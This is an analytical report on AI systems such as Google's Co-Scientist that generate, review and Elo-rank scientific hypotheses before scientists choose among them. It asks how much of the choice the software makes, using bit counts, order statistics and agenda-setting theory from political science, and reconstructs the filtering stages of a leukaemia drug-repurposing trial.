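# Who chooses what gets researched when AI ranks and filters the hypotheses

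## How AI systems reduce many hypotheses to a short list

Some AI systems generate hundreds or thousands of scientific hypotheses, rank them and show the top ones to a scientist, who picks which to test. The best documented is Co-Scientist, which Google built on its Gemini language models. Google first described it in a preprint in February 2025. *Nature* published the study on 19 May 2026, the same day as a paper on Robin, a comparable system from the research organisation FutureHouse.

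*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Google's trials, which looked for drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The search covered 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists received thirty top-ranked proposals and picked five to test on cancer cells. They could have picked a different five, but only from those thirty, because they were not shown the other candidates.

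In this report, a candidate is a generated hypothesis under consideration, and the pipeline is the whole sequence from research goal to experiment. Within the pipeline, filters remove some candidates and a ranker orders the rest. The scientist sees a short list, and whoever picks from it is the selector.

### From a research goal to a field of candidates

A run of Co-Scientist starts when a scientist types in a research goal, which can be anything from a single sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. An automatic check rejects goals that look unsafe. The system then converts the goal into a short plan of preferences, constraints and the criteria, such as novelty, by which it will later compare hypotheses.

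In one of the paper's examples, a scientist wanted a new hypothesis about the cause of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor neurons. The scientist specified a particular chemical change in the pores of the cell nucleus and asked for a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. The plan reduced this request to two criteria, novelty and feasibility, plus a constraint that the hypothesis be correct and new. Scientists can set the criteria themselves; otherwise, a default set applies.

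Several "agents" now take over, each a language model running under its own set of instructions, sometimes with tools such as web search. In the published experiments every agent ran on Gemini 2.0, so the same model family wrote the candidates, reviewed them and judged between them. The design also works with other models, and Google has since released newer ones. A Supervisor agent assigns the tasks. According to the pseudocode in the paper's supplement, the run continues until either the number of candidates or the number of matches per candidate reaches a maximum. The pseudocode doesn't specify either maximum, so presumably whoever configures the system decides how many candidates it can produce.

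The Generation agent writes the first candidate hypotheses using several methods. It can search the literature, summarise what it finds and propose something that builds on it. It can chain together intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they held. It can also review the existing candidates and propose ideas in areas they don't cover. The most elaborate method is a simulated discussion among experts, with the model playing all the parts. The model is prompted to start with three distinct hypotheses, criticise and improve them over three to five turns (ten at most), and finish with one idea, so some selection happens before a hypothesis even becomes a candidate.

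### The reviews

Each candidate then goes to a Reflection agent, which acts roughly as a peer reviewer. The first review is quick, uses no web search, and is meant to discard candidates that are flawed, already known or otherwise unsuitable. Candidates that pass get a full review with a literature search. A "deep verification" review breaks a candidate into its assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and checks each independently. A false assumption doesn't necessarily rule out a candidate, so the agent has to decide whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a later revision could repair it. Other reviews check whether the candidate would explain puzzling results in earlier papers, or step through the proposed mechanism to see where it might fail. A safety check also removes some candidates before they reach the user.

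The quick review, which doesn't use search, may misjudge ideas. Gottweis and colleagues tested the Reflection agent on ideas from published papers, which should score low for novelty and high for correctness. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Correctness scores rose from 7.4 without search to 8.46 with it. So a reviewer without search mistakes old ideas for new ones and somewhat underrates sound ones. The full review can catch old ideas that the quick review let through, but it can't correct the rejection of a sound idea, because rejected ideas don't get a full review.

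How often that happens is hard to tell, partly because the paper describes the step in two ways. In the main text, the quick review discards some candidates, but in the pseudocode, the review function sends every candidate on to the next stage. Google's public account matches the main text. In *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, Meares (2026) writes of "vetted ideas" going forward. Anyone assessing a running copy of such a system should find out which version it follows, because discarding candidates affects the field very differently from only commenting on them.

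### The tournament and its judge

The next stage is a tournament, in which the system makes many comparisons between two candidates at a time and turns the results into a ranking. Each match is decided by an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to score candidates or, as here, to choose the better of two. In the simpler version of Co-Scientist's match, the prompt contains the goal, the criteria, both candidates and a review of each. It also includes an instruction to disregard any numerical scores in the reviews, since scores from separate reviews may not be comparable. The model writes a short rationale and ends with a 1 or a 2 to indicate the winner. It cannot declare a draw, and the verdict does not record the margin of the win.

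Systems compare hypotheses in pairs, even though the reviews already contain scores, partly because of that comparability problem and partly because scores tend to bunch together. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, contrasts the compressed scores from rubric marking with the wider spread from head-to-head matches. In the same study, domain experts and an LLM judge evaluated 1,500 pairs. Their rankings were close overall, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), but the figure was 0.53 in biomedicine, the field where Google has mostly tested Co-Scientist.

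Candidates near the top of the table get a longer match. The model simulates a panel of experts who question and criticise both candidates, again usually for three to five turns, and then names the winner. Gottweis and colleagues found that this debate format picked the better of two strong candidates more reliably than the simple prompt and reduced a bias towards whichever candidate was presented second. Because debates take more computation, candidates further down are compared with the simple prompt, which is more prone to that bias.

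The ranker matches only some pairs of candidates against each other. It favours matches between similar candidates, using a Proximity agent's map of which ones resemble each other, and gives priority to new candidates and those already doing well. An early defeat may therefore set a candidate back by more than the points it loses, because it then has fewer matches in which to win them back. The paper doesn't discuss this effect.

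### Turning wins into a ranking

Co-Scientist keeps score with Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each candidate carries a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts who will win. If candidates $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

which one can read as the probability that $A$ wins. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. After the match the rating of $A$ becomes

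$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a constant that sets how far a single result can move a rating.

Co-Scientist starts every candidate at a rating of 1200, so when two new candidates are compared, each has an expected score of 0.5. With $K = 32$, the winner gains $32 \times (1 - 0.5) = 16$ points and rises to 1216, while the loser drops to 1184. An unexpected result changes the ratings more. A candidate at 1200 has an expected score of only 0.24 against one at 1400, so it would gain about 24 points by winning, while the higher-rated candidate would gain fewer than 8.

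The value of 32 is conventional in chess and serves only as an illustration. Co-Scientist's pseudocode sets the starting rating at 1200 but gives no $K$ for calculating new ratings from the outcome. Google has not released the source code, so outsiders can't look it up. The choice of $K$ matters somewhat, because a few recent matches can reorder the table if it is large, and a good candidate that arrives late may not have time to climb if it is small.

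Elo updates ratings one match at a time, so the same results in a different order can produce different final ratings. The Bradley-Terry model, a common alternative, gives each candidate $i$ a strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. It finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses at once. Under either method, a high rating means that this particular judge tends to prefer the candidate, and separate evidence is needed to show that the candidate is also better science.

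### Winners shape the next round

Co-Scientist uses the tournament results to generate new candidates as well as to rank existing ones. In the pseudocode, an Evolution agent takes the top five candidates and produces new ones from them. It may combine the best parts of two, simplify one so that it is easier to test, or use the whole group as inspiration for something unlike any of them. The originals stay in the tournament unchanged. The new candidates go through review and then enter with a rating of 1200, like every other candidate.

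A second channel is the Meta-review agent, which reads the reviews and debate transcripts and summarises the weaknesses that keep coming up. The system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. The paper gives the example of an ALS drug that can't get from the blood into the brain. Perhaps 90% of individual reviews would mention that problem. Once it is in the summary, every later review should include a check for it, and the Generation agent is less likely to propose such drugs. This is useful when the objection is right, but a mistaken objection that recurs often enough would spread in the same way.

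The effect on the short list seems to be large. For each of 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues divided the candidates into ten groups by when in the run they appeared, and looked at the ratings of the best in each group. These ratings rose from the first group to the last. The system produced the ratings itself, so they are weak evidence that the late candidates are better science, but they are decent evidence that a short list comes mostly from late in the run, after earlier verdicts have influenced what gets written.

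At the end, the Meta-review agent writes a research overview that sets out the main directions and suggests experiments. In the pseudocode, the agent works from the top ten candidates. The scientist receives this overview along with the ranked list.

### Where the scientist can step in

Gottweis and colleagues list five ways a scientist takes part. She defines the goal and can refine it after seeing some candidates. She can write reviews, which the system uses when evaluating and improving candidates, and she can contribute her own hypotheses. She also makes the final selection from the ranked list.

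Contributing a hypothesis gives a scientist only limited power, because her idea enters the tournament alongside the system's own and the same LLM judge determines how far it advances. Human ideas can do well there. In one experiment, experts supplied their best guesses for 15 difficult biomedical problems. As the system refined these guesses, their ratings eventually overtook those of the candidates it had developed on its own. But none of the five powers lets a scientist overrule a match or restore a candidate that a filter removed. The system logs all its activity, so anyone with access to the logs should have a record of the discarded material.

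Scientists also spend little time on this process, which is much of its appeal. For the leukaemia study, a clinician wrote the prompt in less than an hour, and reviewing the output and choosing what to test took about three hours. The paper's other two biomedical studies, on liver fibrosis and antibiotic resistance, took similar amounts of time. The scientists involved said the work would otherwise have taken days or weeks.

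How much people intervene during a run varies. In one part of the leukaemia work, the system received no expert feedback before it produced its list, and experts then chose three drugs from the top. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., 2026) describes a later extension of Co-Scientist connected to laboratory equipment. People intervened much more in its materials science project, where they gave the system 25 rounds of feedback as it worked out a safer way to make a class of very thin materials, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The same extension ran its computer-science projects fully autonomously, with no person making the final selection.

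### How widely researchers use such systems

Access started small and is growing. In May, Google DeepMind announced in *Co-Scientist* (2026) that individual researchers would get the system through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. It invited them to register their interest and promised that access would begin within weeks. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias presented three experimental tools built on Co-Scientist and other Google systems. Three weeks after the announcement, Meares still wrote that researchers "will" get Hypothesis Generation. Google has also been previewing a version for large organisations, including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science business and the US National Laboratories. Researchers from more than 100 institutions took part in development, but the announcement gives no number of users.

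People outside Google can build something similar. The paper's supplement includes the prompts and pseudocode, and programmers had already posted open-source imitations based on the 2025 preprint. These imitations vary a good deal, and what is true of Google's pipeline may not apply to them.

### Two answers

According to the developers, oncologists chose the five leukaemia drugs. Gottweis and colleagues state that scientists always make the final decisions, using their expert judgment. Google DeepMind makes users responsible for any decision they base on the output. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both stress that a scientist stays in the loop. Outside observers mostly describe the process the same way. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes researchers as setting the objectives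 and deciding which proposals deserve an experiment. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits expert scientists with guiding the leukaemia work and setting the laboratory priorities. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, envisage this division of labour continuing even when AI continuously checks hypotheses against new results.

This answer has much in its favour. The scientist writes the goal, which determines what kind of candidate the system produces. If she also sets the criteria, the ranker applies her standards, much as a research assistant would. She can reject the entire list. The oncologists looked for drugs that act on several of the disease's pathways at once, and for evidence of relevance to this particular leukaemia, rather than just taking the top five. No scientist has ever chosen from the full range of possible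 hypotheses. Before these systems existed, she chose from what she had read and what her colleagues happened to mention. That was also a short list, and nobody had deliberately ranked it. Thirty proposals from a wide search might give her more real choice than she had before.

The opposing view is that most of the choosing is done before the scientist sees the list. Google DeepMind says that Co-Scientist can explore thousands of research directions. If a thousand candidates become thirty, a language model has filtered out 970, and the human chooses only among the rest. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a rival approach, describes the template behind such systems as one in which the LLM "proposes-and-adjudicates". Adjudicating may be the more important of the two tasks. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) notes that researchers in this area treat generating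 hypotheses as largely solved, and that the harder problem is deciding which of many plausible ones are correct or promising. On this view, the scientist can still veto or approve what remains, but the software does the part that used to require scientific judgment.

The scientist's goal and criteria also may not carry enough of her judgment into the filters, because a page of instructions leaves out most of what an experienced scientist knows. *Conjecture machines*, a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents in science, acknowledges that base models lack tacit knowledge, the craft that people develop through years of practice and failure and find hard to put into words. A scientist with that knowledge might keep a hypothesis that looks weak on paper, but only if the filters haven't already removed it. Gottweis and colleagues themselves mention a risk that such systems make research directions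 more alike.

The two sides agree on how the pipeline works but disagree about what the oncologist would have chosen if she had seen every candidate drug. If she would have chosen the same five, the ranking only saved her some weeks of reading. If she would have chosen drugs that didn't make the list of thirty, it is much harder to say that the choice was hers.

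## What it means to say that a stage made the choice

Whether the oncologist would have picked the same five drugs from the full field is a question about cause: change one part of the pipeline, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the result moves. People who say "the AI chose" or "the scientist chose" don't always mean that. Some mean that one stage threw out most of the options. Others mean that one party laid down the standard and could have sent the list back. These can give different answers for the same pipeline, so it helps to treat them as four separate tests:

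1. How much of the field did the stage remove?
2. Would a different ranker have changed the final pick?
3. Would a different selector have changed the final pick?
4. Who set the criterion, and who can reopen the list?

The amount removed has a natural unit. A stage that cuts $N$ candidates to $n$ performs

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

bits of selection, so halving the field is one bit. Cutting 1,000 candidates to ten is 6.6 bits, and picking one of those ten is another 3.3. Bits add up along a pipeline (here to about 10), which makes it easy to work out each stage's share. In the leukaemia trial, the oncologists' own step from thirty proposals to five comes to 2.6 bits.

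Swapping the ranker or the selector gives a clear answer only if the replacement is specified. A "different ranker" could be the same model run a second time, another model with the same criteria, or the same model with new criteria. The same hypothesis might be picked after a rerun but not under new criteria. Similarly, a replacement selector from the scientist's own laboratory will probably agree with the scientist more often than one from another field.

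The test of control instead concerns what people could have done, whether or not they did it. A scientist who wrote the criterion, can read the rejected hypotheses and can order another run has control even when she accepts the top-ranked hypothesis without much thought. She may have chosen carelessly, but it would be odd to say that the ranker made the choice for her.

### Why the number of bits misleads

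Suppose a system writes 1,000 candidates and 900 of them are nonsense, such as proposals that contradict basic chemistry. A filter that discards all 900 performs 3.3 bits of selection. A ranker then cuts the remaining 100 to 10, which is also 3.3 bits. By this measure, the two stages did the same amount of selection. But no scientist would have picked any of the candidates the filter discarded, so the filter only saved her reading time. The ranker discarded 90 candidates that she might have wanted.

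The number is also easy to inflate. If the generator writes more nonsense, the filter's bits go up but the final pick stays the same. A stage can also determine the outcome while removing almost nothing. Deleting one candidate out of 1,000 is only 0.0014 bits, but it changes what gets tested if the scientist would have chosen that candidate.

A better count would weight each candidate by the chance that the scientist would have chosen it. Let $P$ be the probability that her pick from the full field would have survived the stage, and count $-\log_2 P$ bits. For the nonsense filter, $P = 1$ and the count is zero. If every candidate was equally likely to be her pick, $P = n/N$ and the formula gives the plain count. So the plain count is right when a stage's discards are unrelated to her preferences, and too high when the stage tends to keep the candidates she would favor. No system's logs include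 $P$, so estimating it requires scientists to look through the discards.

### A worked example with two qualities

In a simple model, each of 1,000 candidates has two scores. The first rates the quality the ranker measures, such as agreement with published evidence. The second rates the quality the scientist cares about, such as how much she would learn from the experiment. Both scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To begin with, they are independent, so knowing one score doesn't help predict the other. The ranker keeps the ten candidates with the highest first scores. The scientist reads those ten and picks the one with the highest second score.

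To find out how her pick does on the ranker's quality, we need the average score of the top ten. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for this kind of problem. The expected value of the $r$-th highest of $n$ normal draws is

$$n\binom{n-1}{r-1}\int_0^1 z(u)\,u^{n-r}\,(1-u)^{r-1}\,du$$

where $z(u)$ is the score that a single draw falls below with probability $u$. Averaging over the top ten ranks of 1,000 gives about 2.65. The scientist chooses among the ten on grounds that have nothing to do with the ranker's quality, so her pick also averages 2.65 on it.

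On her own quality, the ten are no better than ten random candidates. For the best of $n$ random draws there is a shortcut, which Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give as

$$\left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

The scientist's pick from the ten hypotheses she sees averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the quality she cares about. It would have averaged 3.24 if she had seen all 1,000.

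The same calculation works for other list lengths. The two qualities are assumed to be independent in every column except the last, where their correlation is 0.5.

| Candidates shown | Pick's score on the ranker's quality | Pick's score on hers | Pick's score on hers, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 1.54 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | 2.16 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.51 | 3.1 |
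| 1,000 | 0 | 3.24 | 3.2 |

With ten candidates on the list, the pick gets 82% of the score that the ranker could have reached by choosing alone, and just under half of what the scientist could have reached alone. She would have to read about forty candidates before the pick scored as well on her quality as on the ranker's. There is still a decent argument for short lists, because reading the first ten candidates, 1% of the field, gains her 1.54, and reading the other 990 would add only 1.70.

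If we replace the ranker with one that measures an unrelated third quality, the new top ten will have an average of 0.1 candidates in common with the old one, and the final pick will change more than 99% of the time. If we instead replace the scientist with a colleague whose taste is unrelated to hers, the pick will change 90% of the time. So both the ranker and the scientist made a difference, and it doesn't make much sense to divide the choice between them into shares that add up to 100%.

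The ranker and the scientist affect different things, though. Any selector whose preferences are unrelated to the quality the ranker ranks by will make a pick that averages 2.65 on that quality. The scientist's pick will average 1.54 on the quality she selects for with any ranker that ignores it. Roughly speaking, the ranker determines what sort of hypothesis the laboratory tests, and the scientist determines which one of that sort.

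Real criteria usually overlap. With a correlation of 0.5, a candidate's score on her quality is half its score on the ranker's plus an independent remainder. The ten candidates on the list therefore start about 1.3 standard deviations above average on her scale, and choosing the best of them adds another 1.4 or so, which makes 2.7. That is only about half a standard deviation less than she would have got from the full field. However, the candidate that she would have liked best of all 1,000 makes the list only about one time in five. (The weighted count from above then gives a little over 2 bits to the ranker, compared with 6.6 on the plain count.)

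So she usually loses her favourite hypothesis and gets one that is nearly as good. The ranker does little harm to the quality of the research, but about 80% of the time it changes which hypothesis gets tested.

### When both want the same thing

The example assumes that the ranker and the scientist are measuring different qualities. Often both are looking for the same thing, such as the hypothesis most likely to be true, and each makes mistakes. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses this case, with an algorithm that cuts $n$ items to $k$ and a person who picks one of the $k$ but can't see the rest. In the paper's main model, each party ranks the items, possibly with errors, and a ranking is less probable the more pairs it has in the wrong order.

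In an example with three items, each pair ranked in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The algorithm and the person, each working alone, rank the best item first 57% of the time. If the algorithm gives the person its top two and she chooses between them using her own independent ranking, they find the best item 60% of the time. The gain comes from cases where the algorithm ranked the best item second and the person chose it. These slightly outnumber the cases where the algorithm ranked it first and she chose the other item. Donahue and colleagues prove that this gain holds in general for a list of two when the algorithm and the person are equally accurate.

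The result reverses if the person anchors on the algorithm's order, treating it as evidence of the truth. In the extreme case, she takes that order as correct and only adds her own errors to it. The pair then find the best item 48% of the time, which is worse than either alone. Replacing her with someone who anchors as heavily would tell us little, because the second person would often pick a different item through random error rather than judgment. How heavily scientists anchor is a question for experiments.

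### What political scientists know about agendas

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s. In a study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl had suggested a rough test of people's influence based on how often they successfully start a policy or veto someone else's. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, replied that a researcher who studies only decisions will miss a second way people exercise power, which is by sustaining values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up at all.

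Bachrach and Baratz discuss a citizens' commission in New Haven that never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl concluded that the commission had almost no power. They pointed out that it might have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike. The record of votes would be the same in both cases.

Co-Scientist feeds recurring criticisms back to the agent that writes new candidates, so a kind of drug that keeps losing may stop appearing. The ranker then has fewer such candidates to reject. Its role, measured in bits, doesn't grow, although its verdicts now affect what the system writes as well as what it shows. The missing candidates wouldn't appear in any log of discards because the system never wrote them.

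Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer can gain by controlling the agenda. In their model a "setter", such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back budget fixed in advance by law applies. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

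Suppose the voter who decides the outcome would like to spend 10 million dollars, and minds overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fall-back is 8 million, she will accept anything up to 12 million, so the setter asks for 12. If the fall-back is 4 million, he can get 16, and if it is zero, he can get 20. Open competition between proposals would produce 10 million in every case. The setter therefore gains more from being the only one who can propose when the fall-back is worse for the voter.

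Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon, where a school district could raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. The model predicts larger school budgets in the districts where it was zero, other things being equal. Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the best size for the new bridge shouldn't depend on the old one's condition.

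The scientist also has a fall-back, which is whatever she would test without the list. In the earlier example of a list of ten hypotheses with independent qualities, if her own best idea is only average on the quality she cares about, there is a 99.9% chance that something on the list is better. The chance falls to 82% if her idea is one standard deviation above average, and to 21% if it is two. So the same short list could largely decide what a newcomer tests but have little effect on an experienced scientist with a good idea of her own. A laboratory that stops developing its own ideas because the system supplies plenty is making its fall-back worse.

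The order in which people consider options can also matter. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) began with a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to have in its fleet. Plott and Levine were members who had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier meetings had already narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, which is about ten bits of selection, but the strong disagreements were over the few hundred that remained. After the club's vote, they ran laboratory committees and concluded that within some range of circumstances one can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda, though they didn't claim to know how wide that range is.

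A three-person committee shows how this is possible. One member prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the last prefers C to A to B. Different majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. As long as the members vote honestly at each step, whoever sets the order of the votes can get any of the three results. A panel of scientists working through a short list in rounds could be in the same position without realising it.

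### Where the comparison fails

The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model has an aim of his own, and he uses his knowledge of what voters will accept to push the budget as far from their wishes as he can. A ranker need not have an aim, and the one in the worked example does not predict what the scientist will accept. She lost out there because the ranker ignored the quality she cares about, which is much less harmful than working against it. If a ranker's errors are random, they don't push research in a consistent direction.

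But an effect can be consistent without being intended. Bachrach and Baratz remark in a footnote that those who dominate may be "not conscious of it themselves", because nobody has seriously challenged their position. A ranker that scores familiar mechanisms slightly higher would shift what laboratories test, run after run, even if nobody intended it.

Their follow-up paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963), supports the comparison less well because it defines power narrowly. A has power over B only if their values conflict and B complies because he fears losing something that matters more to him. In their example, a sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has exercised authority rather than power, since the two agree about what should happen. A ranker can't threaten anyone, so by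 this definition it has no power over the scientist. If she endorses its criterion, its role is closest to authority. If she doesn't, and never learns what it discarded, the definition of power still doesn't fit, because she had nothing to comply with or refuse.

The scientist can also run the system again, while Romer and Rosenthal's voters vote only once. She can use a competing system or ask a colleague, whereas the setter's advantage depends on nobody else being able to make a proposal.

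A rerun helps her a lot if she can change the ranker's criterion, but not very much otherwise. Suppose she orders a second run with 1,000 new candidates and the same ranker, and picks the best from both lists. Her pick averages 1.87 on her own quality instead of 1.54, and still averages 2.65 on the ranker's. She would need a hundred runs to reach the 3.24 that she could have had from one full field, but a single run would be enough if she could get the ranker to measure her quality accurately.

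A later result in agenda theory gives some reason for caution about repeated offers. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a setter who makes a series of proposals, each suited to what the previous vote left in place. Even though the voters are sophisticated and the setter can't commit to future proposals, he gets his favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, if preferences meet a condition that holds in many realistic settings. The result concerns legislatures and a setter with aims, so it doesn't carry over to a lone scientist with a ranker. It might apply to a panel if the person who decides what the panel sees next has a favourite.

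### Isn't this just delegation?

The main objection to saying that a stage made the choice is that scientists have never seen most of their options. A literature search returns a few dozen papers out of millions. A doctoral student tries several approaches and reports on the two that looked promising. Funding agencies reject many applications before the full panel discusses them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how a senior scientist may ask a junior colleague to run a series of simulations and come back with an interpretation. Nobody concludes from such cases that the student or the search engine chose the research, and a scientist who gives the instructions is making the choice by delegating.

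In the worked example, this objection is clearly right if the ranker measures exactly what the scientist cares about. The ranker removes 99% of the hypotheses, but her favourite is always among those left, so she can still choose it.

 

The objection is also right about the baseline. The figure of 3.24 applies only if she could have read all 1,000 candidates, and she probably couldn't. If she only has time for ten, her real alternative might be ten at random, and the best of those would also average 1.54 on her quality. An unrelated ranker leaves that average unchanged and adds 2.65 on a quality that may be worth having. A ranker with a correlation of 0.5 raises her result from 1.54 to 2.7.

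The correlation can also be negative. At −0.5, the best of her ten averages about zero, so she has used her reading time on candidates that mostly lack what she wants. This could happen if she wants novelty and the ranker rewards feasibility. DeBardeleben cites experiments by O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues in which specially trained models produced hypotheses that an LLM judge scored as more feasible but less novel than those from a simpler method.

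Scientists have always delegated, but their delegates can still decide what gets researched. Funding panels affect what scientists research, which is why applicants complain about them. If a student didn't report a failed approach that her supervisor would have pursued, the student changed the outcome, and the swap tests would show this. The tests apply to both people and software, and they may well show that some scientists controlled less of their own research than they thought.

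The older filters differed from an AI ranker partly in that there were many of them and they made different mistakes. A student in one laboratory might try what a student in another had overlooked. If many laboratories use the same ranker, they may all overlook the same things. DeBardeleben warns that projects ranked individually can each look plausible while all of them rest on one mistaken assumption. He also warns that agreement among several models proves little if they share training data. He suggests reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest.

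Another difference is how a scientist finds out that her delegate has misunderstood her. A student who drops an approach can mention it to the supervisor, who can say that it was the interesting one. Over the years the student learns what deserves a second look. If a ranker misapplies her criterion, the error shows up mainly in the hypotheses it discards. If she never looks at those, she may not notice that the system is applying a somewhat different standard from hers.

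## Counting what each stage removed

A scientist who wants to look through the discarded hypotheses needs to know how many there were, which stage removed them and whether anyone saved them. Published accounts rarely give all of this information in one place, but a reader can usually piece together a rough version from the paper, its supplement and the software's output files.

### How to reconstruct the record

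Counting is easiest if it starts with the laboratory tests, because papers name the candidates that people tested. From there, one can work backwards to the research goal, asking at each stage what list the candidates came from, how long it was, and who or what had shortened it. For each stage, the record should give the number of candidates going in and coming out, the rule for selecting them, who or what applied it, and whether the discarded candidates are kept where a scientist could read them.

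The number leaving each stage should equal the number entering the next. If the two differ, either a stage is missing or two sources are describing different things. Both pipelines below have such mismatches.

A person and a language model often apply a rule together. For example, the person may set a pass mark of 4 out of 5 while the model assigns the scores. Changing either the pass mark or the scores changes the list, so the record of who applied the rule should name both the person and the model.

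The count of what a ranker removed should start from the hypotheses it compared. For example, 2,300 drugs can form about 2.6 million two-drug combinations. If a system writes up and ranks only 500 of them, the ranker has chosen among 500. Counting from 2.6 million would credit it with rejecting combinations it never compared.

Rejected hypotheses are saved only if someone decides to save them. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik envisions AI keeping a record that links each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it. That would make it easy to trace a tested drug back to its hypothesis. But an untested hypothesis has no result, so a full count also needs entries for the rejected ones.

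### The leukaemia trial, stage by stage

The search paired the 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer, giving 78,200 possible pairs. Each pair is a candidate hypothesis that the drug might treat the cancer. In their supplement, Gottweis and colleagues report how the system scored 40,696 of these pairs from 1 to 5 in its reviews.

| Review score | Drug-cancer pairs | Average per cancer |
|---|---|---|
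| 5 | 202 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,576 | 46 |
| 3 | 6,473 | 190 |
| 2 | 17,404 | 512 |
| 1 | 15,041 | 442 |

The counts already don't add up at this stage, because the supplement has no score for 37,504 possible pairs. The system may never have written proposals for them, or it may have rejected them at the quick first review. They may also have had scores but no entry in the gene database the team used next, since the published breakdown compares the scores with that database. For instance, an antibiotic that targets a bacterial protein has no human target gene to look up. The paper doesn't say which explanation is right, and they have quite different implications for who did the choosing.

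The team then applied two cuts. The first required a review score of at least 4, which left 1,778 pairs. The second used the Cancer Dependency Map, a public database built from experiments in which researchers disable genes in cancer cells to find which ones the cells need to survive. It gives the probability that a particular kind of cancer cell depends on a particular gene, and the team required a probability of at least 0.99 for the drug's known target. Gottweis and colleagues call this a rapid sanity check. They don't report how many pairs passed both cuts, or how many of those concerned leukaemia.

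Finally, the team ranked the pairs by a combination of the two scores, and oncologists received the thirty top leukaemia candidates. This selection rule doesn't contain an Elo rating, although the tournament is the best-known part of the system. It also leaves little to rank by. Every pair that passes both cuts has a review score of 4 or 5 and a gene score between 0.99 and 1. An average cancer has only six pairs with a 5, so most of a list of thirty would be pairs with a 4, in an order that depends on differences of less than 0.01 in the gene score. (The team may have used something else to break ties.)

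### Splitting the selection

The comparison between the earlier stages and the oncologists' 2.6 bits depends on how many leukaemia candidates there were at the start. If leukaemia had an average share of the scored pairs, there were about 1,197, and cutting those to thirty takes 5.3 bits. If all 2,300 drugs were candidates, the cut takes 6.3 bits, which is the maximum because each drug can pair with leukaemia only once. The earlier stages therefore account for about 67% of the selection on the first estimate and 71% on the second.

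The average-share assumption could be badly wrong without changing the result. The earlier stages removed more than the oncologists unless leukaemia had 180 or fewer scored pairs, which is 15% of an average share.

The table uses the average-share estimate and includes the choice of leukaemia itself.

| Stage | In | Out | Who or what made the cut | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of cancer | 34 cancers | 1 | The research team | 5.1 |
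| Review score of at least 4 | about 1,197 pairs | about 52 | Language model scored, team set the threshold | 4.5 |
| Gene score of at least 0.99, then ranking | about 52 | 30 | Laboratory data and review scores, team set the rule | 0.8 |
| Final choice | 30 | 5 | Oncologists | 2.6 |

The two middle rows are much less certain than their total. In a separate evaluation of Co-Scientist's cancer proposals, 13 of 78 were about leukaemia, far more than an equal share of two or three. If leukaemia also made up 13/78 of the 1,778 high-scoring pairs, about 296 leukaemia pairs passed the first cut. The review score then accounts for 2.0 bits and the rest of the selection for 3.3. The two scores also tend to agree, so some of the pairs that failed one cut would have failed the other anyway, and the table counts those under whichever cut comes first.

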